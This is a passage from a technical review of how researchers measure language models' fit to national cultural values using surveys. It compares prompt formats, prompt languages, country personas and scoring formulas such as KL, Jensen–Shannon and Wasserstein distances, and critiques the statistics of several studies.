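Forced choice makes a model pick an option even if it would normally hedge. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) argue that this hides how well models fit a culture. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and the 24 questions of Hofstede's module. The models answered as a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York.

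The researchers used four formats. In the first, forced choice, the model answered on a numerical scale, for example rating how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. The second reversed the scale. In the other two, the model wrote its opinion of a statement, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and was told either to take a clear stance or to express itself freely. GPT-4o then converted each written opinion into a point on the survey's scale.

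Averaging the published World Values Survey scores over the five models gives these percentages:

| Format | English, three countries: hard score | English, three countries: soft score | German, Germany only: hard score | German, Germany only: soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 43.3 | 66.8 | 34.0 | 63.4 |
| Forced choice, reversed | 35.3 | 66.3 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Open, clear stance | 37.3 | 68.9 | 32.0 | 71.9 |
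| Open, free expression | 40.0 | 70.3 | 40.0 | 79.3 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better when they are less constrained. The soft scores support this, strongly in German and weakly in English, but the hard scores in English suggest the opposite. The paper relies largely on counting which format did best for each model and country. In English, an open format had the best soft score in 10 of 15 cases, but two of the four formats are open, so one of them would score best about half the time by chance. The Bengali results can't be used to test the conclusion because, for all five models, the published figures for the last three formats repeat the English figures for the first three, apparently because of a copying error.

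Reversing the scale hardly changed the average soft score in English, but individual scores rose or fell by 8 points on average, more than twice the gap between forced choice and free expression. GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62 and GPT-4's score for the United States fell from 74 to 49, while Mistral Large 2's score for Bangladesh rose from 57 to 76.

Kabir and colleagues ranked a model's six dimension scores on Hofstede's questions for each country and correlated that ranking with the published one. With English prompts, the average correlation for the United States rose from 0.35 with forced choice to 0.77 with a clear stance and 0.75 with free expression. For Bangladesh, it was 0.38 with either forced choice or free expression, and for Germany it was negative in every format.

 

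These correlations mean little because the unknown constants in Hofstede's formulas affect the ranking. Comparing countries on one dimension avoids this problem. Kabir and colleagues also did this, and they report several results as statistically significant. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of being exactly right, and no result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

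The wording changed along with the format. In the forced-choice version, the model rated how important pleasant colleagues were to the man it was playing. In the open version, the model gave its opinion of the statement "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance". That statement is about Germans in general, so any improvement could come from the change of subject rather than the open format.

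### What the coding step can change

Coding could also raise the soft scores by pulling answers towards the middle of the scale. A coder who has to place a hedged text about abortion between 1 and 10 may well choose the middle. An answer of 5 is never more than five steps from the human answer, so its soft score is at least 1 − 5/9 = 0.44, while an extreme answer can score 0. Soft scores could therefore rise without more exact matches, which is the pattern in the English results. The models' opinions may also have been closer to people's, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

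Kabir and colleagues checked GPT-4o's coding in two ways. Two of them reviewed 200 texts and found the coding 95.7% accurate. They also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 recode 100 texts, and its agreement with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the World Values Survey, GPT-4o's codes differed from the human coders' mostly on questions about God, homosexuality and abortion, where the human coders often struggled to turn an ambiguous text into a number.

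These checks suggest that the coding is fairly reliable, but they don't show that a person who wrote such a text would have ticked the same box. To find out, researchers could ask people to write a text and fill in the survey, then give the texts to the same coder and compare the results with the survey answers.

Other studies give little reason to expect a large benefit from open answers. Ahnert and colleagues found that coded open answers were slightly worse than forced-choice answers at predicting individuals' votes and slightly better at predicting their views on social change. Bravansky and colleagues found a small advantage for open answers, but it was within the margin of uncertainty. A better argument for open answers is that they are closer to how people use chatbots, since users rarely ask for a rating of something like abortion on a scale from 1 to 10.

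### The language of the prompt

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether models answer more like Egyptians in Arabic and more like Americans in English. Their prompts already described a person from a named region of Egypt or the United States, so the language was an additional cue. These are the soft scores, in percent:

| Model | Egypt, in English | Egypt, in Arabic | US, in English | US, in Arabic |
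|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Prompting in Arabic moved the answers of GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat with extra Arabic training, about 3 points closer to Egyptians' answers. It moved the answers of LLaMA-2-Chat itself, which was trained mostly on English text, 3 points further away. The gains were small compared with the gap between the countries. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5's answers were almost 14 points closer to Americans' answers than to Egyptians'.

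*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* varied language and country separately. Ten models, none newer than 2024, answered Hofstede's questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. On average, they fitted the countries best in English, although the Chinese models did slightly better in languages other than English and Chinese. The score was a ratio:

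$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{country's average distance from the 20-country mean}}{\text{model's average distance from the country}}$$

A model that gave the 20-country mean for every country would score exactly 1. The models scored above 1 for only five countries, with the highest score for the United States (1.99) and the lowest for Bangladesh (0.59). For most countries, they did worse than the mean would have. The missing constants in Hofstede's formulas may partly explain this, but either way these scores are a weak basis for choosing a prompt language.

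Studies of newer models disagree about whether prompting in a country's language improves the fit. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, collected stated distributions from models up to GPT-5. Switching from English to the language of a country's questionnaire improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. The gains were modest. For example, when the prompt named no country, the average score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.837, where 1 is a perfect match.

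Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found an even smaller effect. Changing only the language shifted the fit of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models by between −0.034 and +0.012 on a similar scale. They compared one answer per question with the human distribution, so the studies' results may differ partly because of how the answers were collected.

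### Whether better language skills bring a closer fit

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language are also closer to its speakers' values. They used three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model, without naming a country, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. GPT-3.5 coded each reply as for or against, and they correlated the share in favour with the share in the real population.

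Gemma models with better scores on language benchmarks had a closer cultural fit in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The more capable OpenAI models fitted worse in Dutch, and there was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. These trends are uncertain because each family had only three models. The later published version added a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

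The consistency of a model's answers predicted fit better than its language skills did. This is partly because answers that change from one attempt to the next can't correlate strongly with anything. The best correlations with human values were only around 0.4.

*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written by people from 11 language groups and found that a model can perform well in a language overall but still have poor knowledge of its culture.

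*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) covers many more languages, though it measures political neutrality rather than cultural alignment. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. The passages for and against defined a line between the two sides, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell on it.

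Only 12% of the variation in this neutral point was systematic. The other 88% was between differently worded requests for the same model, language and topic. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. On democracy, for example, the neutral passages leaned most towards the case in favour in Arabic and most towards the case against in Japanese. Translation may explain part of the language effect, because swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language.

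Amayuelas and colleagues then used World Values Survey answers on 11 of the topics to check whether the neutral point followed the values of each language's speakers. They found no statistically significant correlation on any topic, though with only 16 languages they could easily have missed one. The check is also indirect, because the neutral point is measured relative to each model's own arguments. If all of a model's Arabic texts on a topic were more conservative than its English ones, its neutral point could still be the same in both languages. The study is therefore good evidence that language changes what models write, but weak evidence on whether those changes bring models closer to the speakers' values.

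### One language, several countries

Suppose 70% of Mexicans and 40% of Argentines agree with a statement. If a prompt in Spanish names no country, a model has one response distribution for both, and it can't match them both. For any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the Wasserstein distance,

$$d(\text{model}, \text{Mexico}) + d(\text{model}, \text{Argentina}) \geq d(\text{Mexico}, \text{Argentina})$$

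Here the two countries are 30 points apart, so however good the model's Spanish is, its two errors must add up to at least 30 points. It could match Mexico and miss Argentina by 30, or agree 55% of the time and miss each by 15.

Researchers can pool Spanish speakers into one reference population, but the result depends on the pooling method. Wedgwood and colleagues pooled the survey's respondents by the language of their interview, while Amayuelas and colleagues weighted countries by their number of native speakers, which gives large countries more influence. A model could move closer to one of these reference populations and further from the other.

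AlKhamissi and colleagues explicitly assumed that a language can stand for its dominant culture. Egypt was the only Arabic-speaking country they included, so GPT-3.5's gain in Arabic could reflect a shift towards Egyptians or towards Arabic speakers in general. Wedgwood and colleagues included Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as separate countries, which makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

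Asking questions in Arabic may not be enough to move a model's answers towards those of an Arab country. Asseri and Asseri placed JEV's default answers on a scale from 0, its answers with an American persona, to 1, its answers with a Saudi persona. The default answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Language may have more effect when combined with a country prompt. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), using a country's language seemed to help models adopt that country's persona on World Values Survey questions.

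A country can also have more than one language. Respondents in Singapore could take the World Values Survey in several languages, including Chinese and English. The French speakers in Wedgwood and colleagues' study were all Canadians, so a model that matched them perfectly could still fit English-speaking Canadians or people in France poorly.

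## Scoring a model against one country

Once researchers have a country's response distribution and a model's answers, they still have to choose a formula that turns the two into a score. The field has no standard one. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 earlier studies, whose scores include accuracy, squared differences between averages, correlations and three measures of distance between distributions. These can disagree about which of two models is closer to a country. Take an invented question with four options, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"):

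| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Model B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

Model A's answers are spread towards both ends of the scale, while model B always picks option 2. In the formulas below, $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, $q_k$ is the share of the model's answers that choose it, and $n$ is the number of options.

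### Scores for single answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are identical to the human ones. If the human answer is simply the country's most common one, model B gets full marks and model A, whose most common answer is option 1, gets nothing. If the researcher instead compares the model with individual respondents, and the model knows only their country, the expected accuracy is

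$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Model A scores 0.18 and model B scores 0.50. A perfect copy of the human distribution would score only 0.36. As in the earlier 60–40 example, this is worse than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy makes more sense for tasks with an answer key, where disagreement between people isn't part of the target.

Soft accuracy gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, using the formula from AlKhamissi and colleagues. Averaged over all pairs of a person and a model answer, it is

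$$\text{soft accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_j \sum_k p_j\, q_k\, |j-k|$$

Here model A scores 0.58, model B 0.80 and a perfect copy of the human distribution 0.72, so soft accuracy also rewards a model for ignoring disagreement. Picking options at random would score 0.63, more than model A.

Random guessing generally does well on soft accuracy. A random guess earns 0.5 on average when a person's answer is at one end of the scale, and more when it is nearer the middle. GPT-3.5's soft score of 47.1% for Egypt is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The model may still have done no worse than guessing, because AlKhamissi and colleagues counted only exact matches for unordered questions and "don't know" answers, and a guesser rarely gets those.

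### Differences between means

For ordered options, a researcher can compare the average answers:

$$\text{difference of means} = \left|\sum_k k\,q_k - \sum_k k\,p_k\right|$$

Many studies rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1, square the difference between the model's answer and the country's on each question, and average the squares over all questions. This gives the mean squared difference. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

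Model A's difference is zero, even though it picks option 1 four times as often as people do and option 2 a fifth as often. Model B is 0.4 steps off. A model that guessed at random would have a mean of 2.5 and would also look better than model B. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found the same problem in real data. Models approximated people's average answers well on questions about quantities, but did worse than a simple baseline when the comparison covered whole distributions.

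Using means also assumes that the steps between options are equal. Means are meaningless for unordered options such as religion, where 1 might stand for Catholic and 4 for Muslim.

### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Total variation distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. Both models score 0.5. The measure ignores the order of the options, so it suits questions whose options have no natural order, such as which of four aims a country should put first.

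A model can have a small total variation distance from a country's answers and still omit an opinion that some people there hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of people who split 70%, 20% and 10% over three options and a model that splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

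Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, penalises such omissions as heavily as possible:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more surprising people's answers would be, on average, to someone who expected the model's shares instead of the true ones. Its unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. The divergence from humans to model A is about 0.98 bits, while the divergence from humans to model B is infinite because half the people chose options to which model B gives zero probability.

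The divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. From the models to the humans, it is 0.93 bits for model A and 1.00 bits for model B, almost a tie. Researchers can also avoid infinite values by giving every option a small minimum share, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose. If model B gives each of its three unused options 1%, the divergence from the humans to model B is 1.7 bits, and with 0.1% each it is 3.3 bits. The choice of minimum matters in practice when researchers sample only ten answers, because even a perfect model would often miss a rare option by chance.

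Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$JS(p,q) = \frac{KL(p \,\|\, m) + KL(q \,\|\, m)}{2}$$

Model A has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.22 bits from the country and model B has 0.31 bits, so model A looks closer. With base-2 logarithms, as in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), the divergence lies between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, model B's score would be 0.22, the same number as model A's in bits. Some papers also report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.47 for model A and 0.56 for model B. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which version and which logarithm they used.

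Model B scores better than model A on some measures that ignore order. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports Jensen–Shannon divergence alongside chi-square divergence, which squares each difference and divides it by the human share. In the example, chi-square divergence is 1.65 for model A and 1.00 for model B, because it heavily penalises a model for overusing options that few people choose.

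Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the least total movement, in scale steps, that turns one distribution into the other. To calculate it, a researcher adds up the shares from the bottom of the scale and compares the running totals $P_k$ and $Q_k$:

$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

The human running totals are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Model A's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so its distance is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 steps. Model B's are 0, 1 and 1, so its distance is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 steps, and the models tie again. To compare scales of different lengths, Saha and colleagues divide the distance by the longest possible move, which is three steps here. Both models then score 0.2.

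If every respondent chose "strongly agree" on a four-point scale, a model that always answered "agree" would be one step away, and a model that always answered "strongly disagree" would be three steps away. But total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence would give both models the worst possible score. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes the number of steps into account but, like the difference of means, assumes that the steps are equal.

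| Score | Suitable options | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the most common answer | Both | 0 | 1 | B |
| Match with a random respondent | Both | 0.18 | 0.50 | B |
| Soft accuracy | Ordered | 0.58 | 0.80 | B |
| Difference of means | Ordered | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| Total variation | Unordered | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| KL divergence, humans to model | Unordered | 0.98 | Infinite | A |
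| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Unordered | 0.22 | 0.31 | A |
| Wasserstein distance, in steps | Ordered | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |

Models A and B have tied scores but make opposite errors, since model A exaggerates disagreement and model B removes it. Reporting the variance of the answers alongside the scores would show this. The variance is 0.64 for the humans, 1.64 for model A and 0 for model B.

Some survey questions have ordered answer options and others have unordered ones, so some researchers combine measures. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. It divides each distance by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match. But the two scales are not equivalent. Model B would score 0.80 on the first and 0.44 on the second, so averages are hard to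 compare between surveys with different shares of the two question types. Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports one score where higher is better and two where lower is better.

### Correlation across questions

A correlation needs several questions. If $x_i$ is the model's average answer to question $i$ (or its share of "agree" answers) and $y_i$ is the country's, the correlation is

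$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all the questions. It shows whether the model agrees more with the statements that people agree with more. Suppose 20%, 40% and 60% of people agree with three statements and a model agrees 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is 30, 20 and 10 points too high. Correlation therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which statements are more popular in a country, but not one who wants to know how popular they are.

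### How much the choice matters in practice

Libovický compared several scores using real answers from four small models released in 2023 and 2024: LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5. The models answered 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, without a country prompt. The questions were worded impersonally to reduce refusals, such as asking how important family is "in human life". The human answers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia and Germany, plus Iran and China as culturally distant countries.

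The models either gave only a number or reasoned first. Libovický also compared greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of zero, with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. These are the English results for the United States, where lower is better:

| Model and prompt | Mean squared difference, greedy | Mean squared difference, sampled | KL divergence, greedy | KL divergence, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
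| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

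Sampling lowered the mean squared difference in all eight rows, by half on average. It also lowered the KL divergence in seven of them, although the paper's text says sampling often raised it. Reasoning before answering made Mistral's match much better under sampling and much worse under greedy decoding.

Libovický concludes that studies using greedy decoding may underestimate how well models fit a country. However, part of the improvement from sampling is probably an effect of averaging. A greedy answer has to be a whole option, while the average of many samples can fall between two options. In the worked example, model B picks the option closest to the human mean and still has a squared difference of 0.018 on the 0-to-1 scale. Averaging varied answers also pulls a model's mean towards the middle of the scale, which is how model A matched the human mean exactly.

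Mean squared difference and KL divergence agreed only partly on which settings fitted best. Their correlation was 0.47 across all countries, languages and settings, but it was 0.83 for Mistral and only 0.28 for LLaMA 3. A researcher studying LLaMA 3 could easily have chosen a different setting as the best by using the other score.

### Links between answers

All of these scores treat each question separately, so they don't measure whether a model reproduces the correlations between answers. In the earlier example about God and abortion, half the people hold each view and 40% hold both, so the correlation between the two answers is 0.6. If half of one model's simulated people gave each answer, but independently, the correlation would be 0. If the same half of another model's simulated people gave both answers, it would be 1. Both models would match the survey perfectly on each question.

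Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this kind of error. For people, $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between answers to questions $i$ and $j$ across respondents. For a model, it is the correlation across repeated runs of the questionnaire. The distance compares the two tables of correlations:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(c_{ij}^{\text{model}} - c_{ij}^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

Mistral with reasoning and sampling scored best on single questions, but its answers correlated with one another in a very unhuman pattern. Its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, whereas the distances between the six countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, so its answers predicted one another much better than Americans' answers did. This may be because the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation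 in each run, with its earlier answers still in context, and kept its later answers consistent with them.

There is only weak evidence of a general trade-off between surface fit and a human pattern of links between answers, although Libovický describes a paradox in which the settings with the best surface fit often have the worst pattern. Mistral without reasoning had the second-best mean squared difference for the United States and the most human pattern of any setting, with a self-correlation distance of 1.17. Across all settings, self-correlation distance and mean squared difference had a correlation of −0.39, which is consistent with a trade-off, but the correlation was negative for only two of the four models.

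Two countries can also have a small self-correlation distance because answers in both are only weakly correlated, which puts the values in both tables near zero. This probably explains why Germany is closer to China (0.64) and Iran (0.66) than to the United Kingdom (0.72). If Libovický scaled the strength of the correlations and the distance in the same way, a model whose answers were completely uncorrelated with each other would be at most 1.66 from Americans. Mistral was about that far away, so the strong correlations among its answers brought it little or no closer to Americans than having no correlations would have.

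Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar gap between single answers and their joint pattern. They used 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, Americans, women and conservatives. To make Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like each group, they compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 with extra training on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

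OpinionGPT was closer to the survey on single questions for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones. They then calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the models' correlations with the human ones:

| | Similarity to the human pattern (correlation) | Typical error in each correlation |
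|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human answers, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One random half of respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The persona prompts reproduced the pattern slightly better, though OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error. Both were far closer to the shuffled answers than to a real second sample. Grouping the questions into 12 topics raised the similarity to 0.240 for persona prompts and lowered it to −0.018 for OpinionGPT. The study tested only one small model, and its correlations describe groups rather than individuals. A model could reproduce all of them and still get the links within a single person's answers wrong.

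Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested whether newer models reproduce the links between one person's answers. In one test, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers to nine of the European Social Survey's 21 questions on personal values, then had it answer the same nine for countries left out of the training. When the model answered each question separately, its distributions were close to the human ones, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014. But Cronbach's alpha differed from the human value by 0.49 on average, so the model's answers to related questions did not vary together as people's do.

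Letting the model see its previous answers cut the error in alpha to 0.09 but raised the divergence on single questions to 0.045. Huang and colleagues then combined the two approaches by generating complete questionnaires and weighting them so that the share of each answer matched the predictions of the model that answered questions separately. This kept the divergence at 0.014 and reduced the error in alpha to 0.03. A model can therefore fit single questions well and still produce a realistic joint pattern of answers, at least when researchers have complete human questionnaires to train on.

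These links matter to a researcher who wants to divide simulated people into types or predict one opinion from another, but less to someone who only wants to know what share of a country agrees with a statement.

### Distances between real countries

A mean squared difference of 0.022 means little on its own. Libovický calculated the same score for pairs of countries:

| Pair | Mean squared difference |
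|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| United States and Germany | 0.016 |
| United Kingdom and Czechia | 0.022 |
| United States and Iran | 0.046 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 |

By this measure, Mistral at its best setting was as far from Americans as Britons are from Czechs. With greedy decoding, its distance from Americans was 0.188, much larger than the distance between any two of the six countries. The comparison is slightly unfair to greedy decoding, which always gives a single answer option, while a country's average can fall between options.

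It also helps to score the model against countries other than the target. EuroLLM, which a European team built for European languages, had a mean squared difference of 0.059 from the United States when it gave sampled numbers in English. It was further from the United Kingdom, Czechia and Germany, and closest to Iran, at 0.045. A researcher who looked only at the American score might have called the fit moderate and missed the closer fit to Iran. This is weak evidence that EuroLLM has Iranian values, because its answering habits could also have produced the result. Measuring whether a model reproduces the differences between countries requires separate scores.

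### Sampling error

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because both the survey and the model's answers are samples. In the worked example, a simple random sample of 1,200 people would have an average total variation distance of about 0.02 from the full population. The error from sampling a model's answers is usually much larger. If a model had exactly the human distribution, a sample of 100 answers would still be about 0.06 away from it on average, and a sample of ten would be about 0.19 away.

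Libovický found that the mean squared difference needed about 100 samples to stabilize and KL divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

When the score is a correlation, researchers can estimate the best possible score by splitting the human respondents into two random halves and correlating the halves' results. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full sample is roughly $2r/(1+r)$, and the square root of that reliability is the correlation a perfect prediction should reach.

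*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how much this ceiling can vary within one survey. For the average answer to each question, the two halves had a correlation of 0.98, which puts the ceiling at about 0.99. The models reached between 0.64 and 0.71, well below it. For a measure based on respondents' ideology, the halves had a correlation of only 0.35, which puts the ceiling at about 0.72, so a model that scored 0.7 on this measure would be nearly perfect.

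### Trivial baselines

A model should also score better than simple baselines that don't use a language model. The simplest gives every option an equal share, and GPT-4's option probabilities failed to beat it in the study by Meister and colleagues. Always giving the country's most common answer is much harder to beat on accuracy, but it does badly on most measures of distance.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer 16 World Values Survey questions as real respondents from 63 countries. The prompts gave each person's country, age group, sex and education, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The baseline was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among similar people in another part of the survey.

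All four models were less accurate than the baselines, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Measuring accuracy favours predicting from a table of the most common answers, but the models also scored worse when near misses received partial credit, and they gave lower probabilities than the baselines to people's actual answers. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well.

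The table has an advantage over the models because it contains other people's answers to the same questions. When a model scores worse than the table, a researcher who already has the survey would predict its respondents' answers better with the table, but the model may still contain some information about the country. A model might also be useful for a new question or a country without a survey, where no such table exists.

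Baselines also exist for the links between answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with the same share choosing each answer and the same rank correlations between questions as the real respondents. According to the literature review in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), this method has performed as well as the best respondents simulated by language models. It also needs complete human data, so it is a demanding standard for a model that has seen only the questions.

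## Asking a model to answer as someone from a named country

A country prompt can range from a single line to a full biography. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both the line "You are a person born in {country} and live in {country}" and a longer persona made from the country's most common answers in the World Values Survey. For India, the persona is Aarav, who believes that children need a head start in thinking for themselves. The demographic profiles that AlKhamissi and colleagues used fall in between. They contain none of the respondent's opinions, whereas Aarav's description gives the model some of the survey's results.

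Prompts also differ in who is said to come from the country. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three wordings. "I am from Egypt" describes the user, "Answer as if you are from Egypt" gives the model a role, and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" asks for a prediction. Khan and colleagues told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer. That wording could favour answers that readers associate with the country over answers that most people there give.

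If a country prompt brings a model's answers closer to Egypt's, the model has learned something about Egyptians and can use it on request. Its answers to an Egyptian who doesn't mention a country could still be far off. A change in distance also doesn't show whether the prompt moved the answers in the right direction. Suppose a model's default answers are at (0, 0) on a map and a country's are at (2, 0). A prompt that moves the model's answers to (5, 0) moves them in exactly the right direction but leaves them 3 units away, further than before. A prompt that moves them to (1, 1) cuts the distance to 1.4, even though they move as far sideways as forwards. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis on eight models and eight countries, found that shorter distances and correct directions did not always go together.

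It also helps to check whether the answers fit another country better. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered Hofstede's questions as French people, and all eight were closer to the United States than to France. But the distances depend on the constants chosen for Hofstede's formulas, so other constants might have made France the closer match.

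### GPT models on the cultural map

The best-known test of country prompts, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024), placed five OpenAI models, all now old, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models answered the map's ten questions first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged the results over ten near-identical wordings, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try a second wording.

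By default, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed on the axis from traditional to secular values. Country prompts had these effects:

| Model | Average distance, default | Average distance, country prompt | Countries brought closer |
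|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries for which a model's fit improves is a poor guide to how much the fit improves. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell by 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

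When GPT-4o was asked to answer as someone from Jordan, its distance from that country fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The same kind of prompt raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, and the match with Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan also got much worse. The match with Finland could have improved by at most 0.20, but that doesn't explain why it got so much worse. The prompt must have moved GPT-4o's answers at least 2.23 units from its defaults, replacing a nearly perfect match with a wrong guess about how Finns answer.

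In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) tested ten models, mostly from 2024, on 63 questions and 11 countries. Naming the country improved the fit more than writing the prompt in its language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Even with these prompts, the models' answers stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

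### The case that models cannot be steered

Khan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA as people from 15 countries. They used two prompts. The first was hand-written, adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues. A program called DSPy produced the second, using half of the questions as training material to search for instructions and worked examples that brought the models' answers closer to human ones.

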